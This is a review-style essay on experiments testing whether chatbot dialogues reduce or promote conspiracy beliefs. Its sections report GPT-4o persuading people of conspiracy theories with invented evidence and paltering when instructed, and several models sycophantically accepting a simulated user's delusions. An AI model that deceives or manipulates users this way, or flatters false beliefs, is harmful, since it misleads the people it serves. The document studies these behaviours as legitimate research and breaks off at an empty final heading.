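*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) followed the 2024 experiment's design with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 and found that belief in conspiracy theories about health fell. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the effect also appears when people think they are talking to a human, which is mainly relevant to why the method works. The 2024 paper's three authors all took part in that study, so it isn't an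 independent replication.

Old conspiracy theories are easier to debunk because people have been collecting evidence against them for decades. Two later experiments, described in the New Atlas article *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, tested theories about recent events. They involved 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, took place within days of the attempt on Trump and had 789 participants. According to New Atlas, the chatbot ran on Google's Gemini and told participants when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion, but still countered the theories. Rand was again among the researchers.

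A smaller replication in the 2024 paper used Lucid, a survey marketplace whose participants tend to be less attentive. Belief fell by 11.0 points among 101 people, but all of them had the debunking dialogue, so there was no control group. Only 211 of the 901 people who entered the survey passed its attention checks.

### Paid volunteers and self-reported belief

The experiments measure what happens when someone reads several long replies from a chatbot and answers them. The researchers paid participants, which helps get them through the conversation, and screened out people who wouldn't write coherently or pay attention. Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many committed believers would choose to talk with a debunking chatbot on their own, and they didn't test people who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups.

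All the main results also rely on what people say they believe. Someone who has just spent eight minutes arguing with a chatbot may lower their rating to seem reasonable, without changing their mind very much. This explanation fits the results from two months later less well, since participants hadn't just argued with a chatbot, and it doesn't easily explain why their ratings of theories they hadn't discussed also changed. But only evidence about behaviour could rule it out.

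The researchers also tried to measure effects on behavior. People in the debunking group said they were more inclined to unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory, and to ignore or argue with others who believe it, but these are only stated intentions. In part of the second study, participants could also sign a petition, written by GPT-4 Turbo, that was meant to oppose their theory. Many of the petitions were useless for this purpose. One person who thought the government was hiding aliens received a petition for greater government transparency about aliens, which a believer would gladly sign. Other people rated 404 of the petitions, and for only 49% of them did most raters agree that the petition was against the theory. The researchers dropped the measure.

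For someone who uses a chatbot to check facts, the most important part of the experiment is the instructions the chatbot received. Before each conversation, the researchers told it to disagree with the person, and told it what the person believed, how strongly and why. Someone who mentions the same theory to a default assistant doesn't tell it to argue, and may leave out the reasons that a good correction would have to address.

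## Which parts of a debunking dialogue do the work

The chatbot in the 2024 experiment gave evidence, fitted it to each person's reasons, stayed civil and was openly a machine. Belief fell by about 20%, a result that Costello and colleagues still report after correcting their data. The experiment didn't vary these features one at a time, so it doesn't show which of them changed people's minds. An agreeable assistant may grant the true part of the claim about jet fuel and steel but leave out the rebuttal. It would still do some good if people change their minds because someone has heard them out politely, but none if they change their minds because of the rebuttal.

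### Persuasion without evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the debunking dialogue on 1,297 people, using GPT-4. Belief still fell when participants were told that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they were asked to debate it, when the AI offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its explanations short. The effect disappeared only in the version where the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

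The dialogue worked even when people knew its purpose, so it doesn't depend on catching them off guard. Short replies worked too, so people don't give in only because long ones wear them down. And if plain information is enough, rhetorical skill can't be the main reason the dialogue works. Some versions may still have been somewhat more effective than others. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, and a gap of four or five points between two of them could easily go undetected.

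The version without evidence is the most like an assistant that stays pleasant but leaves out the facts, although, unlike an agreeable assistant, it was still trying to change people's minds. Its failure suggests that a pleasant manner is not enough to correct a false belief. Manner may still matter, because none of the changes described above made the chatbot rude or contemptuous, and people might well ignore good evidence from a chatbot that was.

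The researchers also looked for mediators, the steps through which a treatment produces its effect. Among the AI's persuasive strategies, only reasoning-based ones significantly accounted for belief change. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, and people who scored higher on open-minded thinking changed more. These findings are weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because someone who gives a specific, checkable reason for their belief invites a reasoned reply and may also be easier to persuade. Most people would also like to think that evidence changed their mind.

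### A verdict without reasons

An assistant can also tell users that they are wrong without saying anything more. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this on a harder subject in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Such theories are centuries old and have deep links to religion, identity and prejudice, so believers might be expected to dismiss evidence. The team found 1,224 American adults who rated at least one of six antisemitic theories above 50 out of 100. One of the theories was that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. These adults were about half of those who completed the survey and passed its attention check.

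One group discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to argue against it. A control group chatted with the same model about working from home. A third group had the same chat as the control group, then read a message that said, without giving evidence, that an AI had evaluated their belief and found it to be a conspiracy theory, and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

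The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and 9.3 points more than the bare message. The message therefore lowered belief by about 4 points more than the unrelated chat, and roughly 70% of the dialogue's effect came from something beyond being told the belief was wrong. The 13.1-point effect is close to those for ordinary conspiracy theories in the 2024 paper, so the history and prejudice behind the theories in this study did not make them much harder to debunk. But the dialogue was less effective with the most antisemitic participants.

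Rabb and colleagues added the message mainly to check whether people lower their ratings just to satisfy the researchers. The message gave people the same cue to do so, but their ratings fell much less than after a conversation. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a whole conversation puts more pressure on a person than a single message does.

The chatbot had instructions not to be "obsequious or sycophantic", to make the strongest case it could, and to focus on facts instead of scolding people. The method evidently doesn't require flattery.

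About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered the questions again. Average belief in the debunking group was 82.3 before the dialogue, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so 80% of the drop remained. By the researchers' preferred measure, which uses each person's immediate change to predict their later one, 49% of the effect remained. They attribute most of the gap between the two estimates to ratings in the control group, which fell without any debunking. By either measure, the effect faded more than in the 2024 experiment, where belief hardly changed over two months.

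Average feelings toward Jewish people did not change significantly. Among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. At the follow-up, a simple comparison of the groups no longer found a significant difference in favourability, but still found one in belief in the theories.

### Fifteen facts on a sheet

If the facts in a debunking dialogue are what reduce false beliefs, a fact sheet should reduce them too. The two experiments on the attempt on Donald Trump's life and the killing of Charlie Kirk tested this. According to New Atlas, the researchers divided their 1,514 participants into three groups. One talked with the debunking chatbot for at least five rounds, which took just under seven minutes on average. Another received a fact sheet with 15 cited pieces of information about the event. The control group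 discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the chat about pets. This was roughly five to seven times the effect of the fact sheet, which implies that the sheet lowered belief by 1 to 1.4 points.

This may be because people believe the same theory for different reasons. Rabb and colleagues used language models to sort the claims that participants gave in support of their antisemitic theories. For the "Great Replacement" theory, which 112 people discussed, 60% of the distinct claims came from only one person each. For the other five theories, the share ranged from 31% to 53%. A sheet of fifteen general facts can't answer reasons that vary this much, and most readers would find only a few of the facts relevant to them.

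However, the comparison doesn't isolate this kind of tailoring. A reader can skim a fact sheet, while someone in a conversation has to read each reply well enough to answer it. The chatbot may also have given more information than the fact sheet. An experimenter could test the effect of tailoring separately by giving some participants the chatbot's replies to a different believer, so that they read as much about the event but get answers to another person's reasons.

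#### When few facts exist

Seven points is about half the effect on antisemitic theories. A model arguing against an old theory has plenty of debunking material, but just after the assassination attempt on Trump, even investigators knew little. The fact sheet contained what the researchers could gather at the time. A model can't have learned about an event that happened after its training ended, so it has to rely on whatever recent information it gets during the conversation.

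New Atlas reports that when the chatbot had little concrete evidence, it stressed the danger of jumping to conclusions and asked people to examine the evidence for their own theory. When it had more, it challenged their claims with facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* likewise attributes the effect after the assassination attempt on Trump to critical thinking and caution as well as factual rebuttals.

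An honest argument should also lower belief less when few facts are known. If nobody yet knows why a gunman was able to get onto a roof, the strongest accurate reply to someone who suspects an inside job is that the evidence doesn't support that conclusion yet. That reply justifies lowering a belief from 80 toward 50, but not close to 0. An expert explanation of how steel behaves in a fire can justify a much larger drop. However, no experiment has randomly varied how many facts the chatbot had on the same subject, and the studies of recent events also used different models and different people. A shortage of facts is therefore only the most plausible explanation for the smaller effect.

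Caution might also carry over to new events better than facts do, since facts about one shooting don't apply to the next. The second attempt on Trump came two months after the first. People who had talked with the chatbot had about half the comparison group's odds of believing that the truth about the new incident would be hidden from the public. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* describes them as "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about it, but halving the odds of a common belief lowers its likelihood by less than half. If 60% of the comparison group held the belief, halving the odds would lower that to 43%, not 30%. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

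### Questions without rebuttals

A chatbot can also challenge a belief without contradicting it. The chatbot in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) was based on street epistemology, a style of conversation in which one person asks another how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that method was. It asked people for their reasons and then for their doubts, and introduced no facts of its own. A polite assistant that avoids contradicting users could easily adopt this approach.

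The researchers surveyed 2,036 Americans and, for each believer, picked the conspiracy theory they had rated closest to 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Some participants then talked with the chatbot. Others wrote down their reservations about the theory or their reasons for believing it. Another group wrote down reservations about an ordinary food claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

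Belief fell significantly in all four groups, and the chatbot did not do significantly better than a blank text box. Even people who listed only the reasons in favour of their theory believed it less afterwards. Meyer and colleagues relate this to the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to think they understand things better than they do until they have to explain them. Someone who writes out the case for a staged moon landing may discover that they remember only one piece of evidence for it.

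The similar fall in every group could also be downward drift in the ratings. Meyer and colleagues selected statements that people had rated highly, so some ratings would have fallen anyway, and no group rated its beliefs twice with nothing relevant in between. Drift was small in the control groups of the 2024 experiment, but those participants had described a theory of their own. Meyer's participants rated statements from a ready-made list and may have held those beliefs more loosely.

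This uncertainty makes it hard to compare the result with *Just the facts*, in which persuasion without evidence failed. Questions may help where unsupported arguments don't, because people take their own doubts more seriously than a chatbot's insistence. Or perhaps neither changes beliefs, and only the experiment with an adequate comparison could show it.

Two further results count against relying on questions. None of the tasks significantly changed beliefs among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, although the fact-based dialogue in 2024 did reduce belief among people who believed nearly every theory on its list. Belief in the food statements also fell about as much as belief in the conspiracy theories. Reflection seems to weaken beliefs whether or not they are true, so it could lower belief in false claims without making people better at telling true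 claims from false ones.

### A person or a machine

People might accept facts from a machine that they would resent from a human, because a chatbot belongs to no party and won't gloat or later remind them that they were wrong. Boissin and colleagues tested whether this matters by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert". In every case, the researchers used GPT-4o and, independently of the label, instructed it to write either in its usual style or in a more human one.

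Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. After two rounds of conversation, belief had fallen by about 10 points among people who discussed a conspiracy theory, but by only 5 among those who discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The ten percent myth is of the second kind, so the larger effect for conspiracy theories may overstate how much a correction would reduce belief in it. However, different people discussed the two kinds of belief, because the researchers asked for the second only when a participant had no conspiracy theory to offer. The researchers also had no group that chatted about something unrelated, so part of the 5-point drop could have happened without the debunking.

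Paul Ballot and colleagues got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines and had them discuss a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4.0. Some believed their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, the researchers invented backstories, delayed replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the sessions only during office hours.

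In a study by Ballot and colleagues, belief fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group when people knew they were talking with an AI, and by 13.8 points more when they thought it was a person. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, because people have less face to lose in front of a machine. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening, and the difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the gap. That analysis can't show whether the perceived neutrality or the change in belief came first, since people may judge a partner neutral because they ended up agreeing with it.

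The experiment by Boissin and colleagues probably underestimated any preference for humans, because only 45% of the people with the "expert" label wrote comments that clearly treated their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. Ballot and colleagues probably overestimated the advantage of the human label, because they removed 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human, about a third of that group, and so may have kept the most trusting. If those 87 had changed their beliefs as much as the people who knew they were talking with an AI, the advantage would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4. If they had changed no more than the control group, it would be about 1.4.

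In both experiments, the same arguments worked at least as well when people attributed them to a human, so people must be persuaded mainly by the messages themselves. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the AI label may have become a disadvantage since the earlier study because people have grown warier of chatbots, or that people care more about the source when the subject is their health.

### Why political opinions moved less

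In the gun control experiment by Rathje and colleagues, a disagreeable chatbot made people's opinions only about 2.3 points less extreme. Debunking dialogues moved belief by three to seven times as much. Part of the gap arises because the experiment measured extremity, the distance from the middle of the scale. Someone whose support drops from 60 to 45 has moved 15 points but is only 5 points closer to the middle, which is 50. Extremity understates movement in this way only for people who cross the middle.

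Perceived bias is an obvious possible explanation, because participants saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested its effect directly in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that any jobs immigrants gain must be lost by natives, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Everyone discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

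Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. Among people who started out strongly attached to the misconception, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one. The warned participants wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that they were defending their side.

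Perceived bias therefore explains some of the resistance, but far from all of it. A 28% reduction in the effect would shrink a 13-point fall to about 9 points, not 2. A chatbot that seems biased because it keeps disagreeing may lose more credibility than one that only comes with a warning, but it would have to lose most of its influence to explain the difference.

The same experiment also shows that a conversation can change beliefs even when the topic is political. Immigration, trade and taxes divide Americans about as sharply as gun control does, yet one short conversation moved beliefs about them by 30% of the scale. Some of that change may have happened without the conversation, since every group had one and the researchers selected people who already agreed with the misconception. But beliefs changed far less in the control groups of the 2024 experiment.

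Another possibility is that people have already heard the arguments about guns, whereas Costello and colleagues argue that many conspiracy believers have never come across a clear alternative explanation. This is probably part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because the debunking dialogue also lowered belief in theories of fraud in the 2020 election, which the press and the courts had already argued over at length.

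The remaining explanations fit the data better. The disagreeable chatbot in the gun control experiment wasn't told to gather evidence against a particular claim. Facts also mattered in the later experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which fits the finding that persuasion failed without evidence. But even the fact-giving chatbots in that experiment left people just 6 points apart, so better instructions wouldn't close the whole gap.

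Policy opinions depend on values as well as facts, which probably explains much of the rest. Someone who learns that a gun law would prevent fewer deaths than they thought can still support it because they think any life saved is worth the inconvenience. But a person who believes explosives brought down the towers loses their reason for that belief when they learn why the towers fell. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by having the same chatbot argue with the same people about a factual claim, such as whether immigration puts natives out of work, and then about how much immigration there should be.

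## The same dialogue used to promote conspiracy theories

The 2024 experiment showed that a chatbot can lower belief in conspiracy theories, but not whether the facts gave it an advantage or a persuasive chatbot would have succeeded on either side. If a debunking dialogue works mainly by giving people evidence, the same kind of dialogue might spread a false belief when the evidence is invented or one-sided. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which a chatbot argued either for or against a conspiracy theory.

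### Participants who could go either way

Participants in the 2024 experiment started with an average belief above 80 out of 100. Someone at 84 can fall by 84 points but rise by only 16, so even a very persuasive chatbot promoting the theory would appear to have little effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues therefore asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with their reasons for believing it and for doubting it. A language model checked that the answers expressed uncertainty, and those whose answers failed could try once more. Participants then rated the theory from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75.

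This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that the results describe people who are wavering and don't show how much further a chatbot could push someone who is already convinced. Not all of the theories were clearly false. Common topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the attacks of 11 September and election fraud, but loosely related subjects such as sightings of unknown animals also passed the check. The truth about a few of these may be unknown.

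The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a promoting or a debunking dialogue. Both chatbots used the same model and matching instructions, except for the side they had to argue. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible, to address the participant's own theory, and not to drift from its side into a neutral explanation. In the first two experiments, they also allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Participants could send between two and ten messages.

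### As far up as down

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points after the promoting dialogue and fell by 12.1 after the debunking dialogue. Two people who both started at 50 but had different dialogues would typically have finished about 26 points apart, at roughly 64 and 38.

Any drift in ratings would affect both groups equally, so that 26-point gap holds without a control group. But a control group is needed to show that the two dialogues were about equally powerful. If ratings would have fallen by 1 point without any argument, the promoting dialogue actually raised belief by 14.6 points and the debunking dialogue lowered it by only 11.1.

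Debunking also produced more very large changes in belief than promoting did, which the averages hide. For example, ten people's beliefs fall by an average of about 12 points if one person drops by 50 and the other nine by 8 each, or if all ten drop by 12. In the first case one person has abandoned the theory, while in the second all ten are still fairly unsure. Limited room on the scale doesn't easily explain why debunking produced more of these large changes, since people near the middle could move equally far in either direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind, but they say this needs more research.

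The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards. The model still argued for conspiracy theories when instructed to, and it persuaded people about as well as the version without safeguards. Anyone who builds a product on such a model gives it instructions in the same way, so a company or government could have used the commercial model to run a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories.

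The dialogues also slightly changed general conspiracy beliefs, such as whether governments hide important information from the public. Scores on a 15-item questionnaire about these beliefs rose after a promoting dialogue and fell after a debunking one. Among participants who scored high at the start, debunking was less effective relative to promotion. This pattern appeared in all three experiments with GPT-4o, although the researchers treat it as exploratory. Debunking may therefore be least effective, relative to promotion, for the people most likely to seek out conspiracy theories.

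### The better-liked chatbot

Participants thought the promoting chatbot made stronger arguments than the debunking one, told them more that they hadn't heard before, and was more collaborative and less adversarial. Trust in AI rose after both dialogues, but more after the promoting one. Each participant talked to only one of the chatbots, but the ratings still suggest that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy.

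The promoting chatbot had an advantage in offering new information because it could make up claims that participants had never heard. Many people also know the official account of a famous event better than the details that conspiracy theorists focus on. This second explanation may matter more, since participants still rated the promoting chatbot slightly higher for new information when the researchers told it to use only accurate claims.

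Participants saw the two chatbots as about equally biased, unlike in the experiments on political opinions. This is probably because the study recruited people who were unsure about a theory, so neither chatbot was clearly arguing against their view. People who already believe a theory may be much more suspicious of a chatbot that argues against it, which would make promoting the theory to them easier and debunking it harder.

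### An instruction to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers again used the standard GPT-4o but told both chatbots to use only accurate and truthful arguments and to put accuracy ahead of persuasion. To see what difference this made, they had a language model pick out every factual claim in the conversations and a second AI system with web search score each one from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true).

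| Version of GPT-4o | Average accuracy score, promoting | Average accuracy score, debunking | Belief after promoting | Belief after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | About 70 | About 79 | Up 13.6 points | Down 12.1 points |
| Standard, lying allowed | About 77 | About 89 | Similar rise | Similar fall |
| Standard, accurate claims only | About 90 | About 91 | Up 4.8 points | Down 11.2 points |

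Telling the chatbot to be accurate reduced the effect of promoting conspiracy theories to about a third of what it was in the first experiment. It barely changed the effect of debunking, because most of the claims needed to debunk a conspiracy theory are true anyway. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the truth can have an advantage, but the advantage appeared only with that instruction.

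The researchers compared separate experiments rather than randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without the instruction, so differences between the volunteers could explain part of the drop. This is unlikely because the debunking effect stayed steady, and people who were harder to persuade should have resisted both chatbots.

The same model scored about 13 points higher on accuracy when the researchers asked it to be truthful, so many of its earlier false claims can't have come from a lack of information.

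#### Where the promoting effect went

One of the two sources of the drop is that the model didn't properly argue for the theory in about 15% of the promoting conversations. The researchers read these conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it laid out accurate facts. Belief fell by about 14 points in these cases, slightly more than in a typical debunking dialogue. Since belief still rose by 4.8 points overall, the other 85% of conversations must have raised it by about 8 points on average.

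The instruction seems to have removed a little over 5 points of the original effect by weakening the arguments, and about 3 more by turning some promoting dialogues into debunking ones. For theories that the model argued both for and against, debunking was still more effective than promoting, but the advantage was small and uncertain, at 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1).

An 8-point rise from almost entirely accurate claims is still substantial. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute it to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that a US House committee concluded in 1979 that Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy, but leave out that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording that a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected as evidence in 1982. A fact-checker who scored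 the chatbot's statement by itself would have to rate it as true.

The researchers' accuracy scores rate claims one at a time, so they can show that the model mostly stopped making things up, but not that it gave a fair account. Even in the earlier experiments, most of the promoting chatbot's claims were accurate. With the safeguards removed, about one claim in five scored below 40, compared with one in ten for the debunking chatbot. The most accurate quarter of promoting conversations in each of the three experiments still raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points. In the first experiment, these conversations were about as persuasive as the average one.

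Those figures suggest that the instruction did more than remove false statements. Perhaps it also made the model add context and caveats, which weaken a misleading argument even when every sentence in it is true. But the figures don't prove that accuracy makes no difference, since nobody randomly assigned the conversations to be accurate, and some theories have more suspicious true facts behind them than others.

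Chandra and colleagues simulated a truthful but selective chatbot, which also misled some users. The dialogues that promoted conspiracy theories show that real people can be misled in much the same way.

### A model that refused

The researchers also tested several newer models, the most advanced available from the leading companies, with their standard safeguards in place and instructions that again permitted lying. They found no consistent advantage for the truth across these models. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

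GPT-4o came from the same company and had complied, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories. But the refusal protects people only when they use that model, and someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory could choose another. A malicious operator would leave out the accuracy instruction, which a company adds to its own product, but would find it harder to switch off a refusal that comes from the model's training.

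### What people would pass on

Because a belief can do more harm if people spread it, participants were asked to write mock social media posts. The debunking dialogue greatly improved what they wrote, while the promoting dialogue had little effect on it.

One explanation is that a person whose belief is at 64 out of 100 still isn't very sure the theory is true, and may hesitate to endorse it in front of friends because doing so can damage their reputation. Someone who has just learned what is wrong with the theory can say so without that risk. If this is right, a promoting chatbot would spread a belief more through its own conversations than through the people it persuades. A chatbot with millions of users could still persuade many people that way.

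The posts were an exercise that participants' friends never saw, but they are somewhat closer to behaviour than a rating on a slider. They also make it less likely that the debunking effect consists only of people giving the answer they think the researchers want, although people can do that in a mock post too.

### Correction straight afterwards

The researchers had a responsibility to correct any false beliefs the chatbot had encouraged before participants left the study. Everyone in the promoting group first read a message explaining that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, then answered questions to confirm that they had understood. They then had a second conversation with an AI that could read the whole first conversation and was instructed to identify each specific false claim and correct it in detail. Afterwards, participants rated their theory a third time.

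Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. If promotion made beliefs harder to correct, we would expect at least part of the earlier increase to remain. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing entrenchment in the strict sense, and the result points against it.

A proper test would compare these people with others who received the same correction without the promotion. The debunking group is a rough substitute. Suppose everyone starts at 50, and take the changes from the first experiment:

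| | Start | After promotion | After debunking or correction | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted, then corrected | 50 | 63.6 | 44.4 | 19.2 |
| Debunked only | 50 | – | 37.9 | 12.1 |

People who had been through a promoting dialogue moved further when corrected, which is the opposite of entrenchment. But their belief still ended up 6.5 points higher than that of people who had only heard the case against the theory. Some of the promotion's effect may have remained after the correction. Or the correction may have addressed the theory as a whole less thoroughly, since the second AI was there to correct the first one's false claims, and participants may have had other reasons to find the theory plausible. The two conversations differed too much for the comparison to show which explanation is right.

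#### The effect of being told

The most important difference from ordinary use is that participants learned the first chatbot had been part of an experiment and had misled them. This gave them a reason to discard everything it had said, including the parts that were true. An ordinary user whose chatbot has supported a false claim gets no such message, and will usually see a correction later, from a friend or a news article, while still trusting the chatbot. The dialogue promoting the conspiracy theory had also raised participants' trust in AI, which could make a correction from elsewhere less convincing.

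A smaller experiment suggests that correction can work without an announcement from the researchers. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told them either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Later in the same session, each person got a correction from Drew, an "expert" chatbot or a webpage. All three lowered belief in the false claim about equally, although groups of 40 may be too small to reveal modest differences. People also went on trusting Drew more when it corrected itself than when the correction came from elsewhere, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

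That result is encouraging for cases where an assistant detects its own mistake. But few people care much about the iron content of spinach. And because everyone in the experiment heard a false claim first, the experiment can't show whether hearing the claim from a chatbot made it harder to correct.

#### The effect of time

In both experiments, people received the correction in the same session, before they had time to repeat the claim to others, find more support for it or build other beliefs on it. Those are the ways a belief would most plausibly become entrenched. The experiments rule out entrenchment within minutes, but that was never very likely.

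A rating taken immediately after a correction can also miss the false claim's remaining influence. False claims tend to keep shaping people's reasoning after they are retracted, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect". *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises decades of research which found that even detailed corrections rarely remove this influence completely. For example, someone may accept that a document about a secret plot was forged and give it a low rating, but still think of the plot when asked why an official resigned. Corrections work better when they supply another explanation, such as the real reason for the resignation.

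Corrections can last. The 2024 debunking dialogues still had an effect after two months, and *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain whose benefits were still detectable two weeks later. But none of the people in those studies had first heard a chatbot argue for the falsehood. Nobody has checked whether a correction given after a promoting dialogue fades faster than the persuasion it was meant to undo.

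### Persuading and agreeing

A chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory has a fixed position before the conversation starts, whereas an agreeing chatbot, like the sycophantic one in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, adopts the user's position.

Promoting and agreeing chatbots would affect unsure people very differently. If a hundred people rated their belief in a theory at 50, half might open the conversation by saying it sounds right and half by saying it sounds wrong. A promoting chatbot as strong as the one in the first experiment would move all hundred to about 64. An equally strong agreeing chatbot would move the first fifty to about 64 and the other fifty to about 36. Each person would move just as far with either chatbot, but average belief would rise by 14 points with the promoting chatbot and stay at 50 with the agreeing one. An experiment that measured only the average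 would therefore show no effect from the agreeing chatbot.

When people already believe a theory, a chatbot that agrees with them and one that promotes the theory both encourage the belief, but to different degrees. A promoting chatbot looks for the evidence most likely to persuade that person and answers their doubts, while agreement may amount to a few approving words. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that one-sided facts mattered more than validation, so an assistant that only says "You may be on to something" is probably much less persuasive than a promoting chatbot. An assistant that also lists six supporting facts comes much closer to a promoting chatbot, whatever its instructions were.

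A chatbot can apparently mislead people with true statements without being instructed to, as the default chatbot did in Batista and Griffiths's number game. The best comparison for this kind of agreement is the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. It raised belief by 4.8 points on average, or about 8 when it actually argued for the theory. Even these figures may be too high for a single affirming reply, since the chatbot was trying to persuade people and had up to ten messages. But the effect could be larger for someone who returns to the same subject every day and gets months of agreement.

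The difference also matters for safeguards. A request to promote a conspiracy theory is explicit, so a model can recognise it and refuse, as GPT-5.2 did. A user who mentions a theory in passing hasn't asked for anything improper, so the model has to identify the false claim and challenge it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that popular chatbots, with no instruction to persuade anyone, debunked false stories from foreign states in about three quarters of cases.

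The Insider's Russian-language article *Чат-боты Grok, ChatGPT-4o и Gemini склонны усиливать бредовые идеи в разговоре* describes a study in which researchers in New York and London gave five models the same history of 116 increasingly delusional messages. By the end of the history, an invented user believed he lived in a computer simulation and had administrator rights over it. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro accepted his beliefs, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant challenged them and urged him to get professional help.

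GPT-4o therefore promoted false beliefs when instructed to and also went along with them without being told to, while versions of GPT-5.2 resisted in both situations. Two models are too few to show that a model that resists in one situation will always resist in the other. GPT-4o mostly confirmed what the user said and added little, but Grok developed the delusion further, which is close to what a chatbot promoting a false belief does. Gemini accepted the imaginary world and argued within it to talk the user out of dangerous acts. This might have made him safer for the moment, but it left his belief uncorrected.

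## Assistants that agree, used by the public to check facts

In a debunking dialogue, researchers decide beforehand which side the chatbot will argue. People who ask a chatbot to check a claim leave that decision to the chatbot, which may call a true claim false or give no clear verdict.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) measured how such mistakes affect belief. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the headlines alone, with a fact check by ChatGPT 3.5, with a button that revealed ChatGPT's check, or with a fact check written by people.

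| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, fewer people believed it than in the group that saw no checks, by 12.8 percentage points. When ChatGPT gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, more people believed it, by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 16.4). DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly labeled false.

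Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who had to read ChatGPT's checks than among people who saw none, a difference that chance could explain. ChatGPT's mistaken and unsure verdicts account for most of the difference. Belief fell by 12.8 points for four of the 20 true headlines, which lowers average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. Belief rose by 9.1 points for two of the 20 false headlines, which raises average belief in false headlines by 0.9 points. The human fact checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly because more people believed the true headlines.

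The unsure replies often said that something was possible but that ChatGPT had no information on whether it had happened. Readers may have taken "possible" as mild support, in which case an evasive reply can implicitly affirm a claim. But this result rests on two headlines and could be due to something peculiar to them. The model was also an early one that had no information about many of the events.

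### Grok and Perplexity on X

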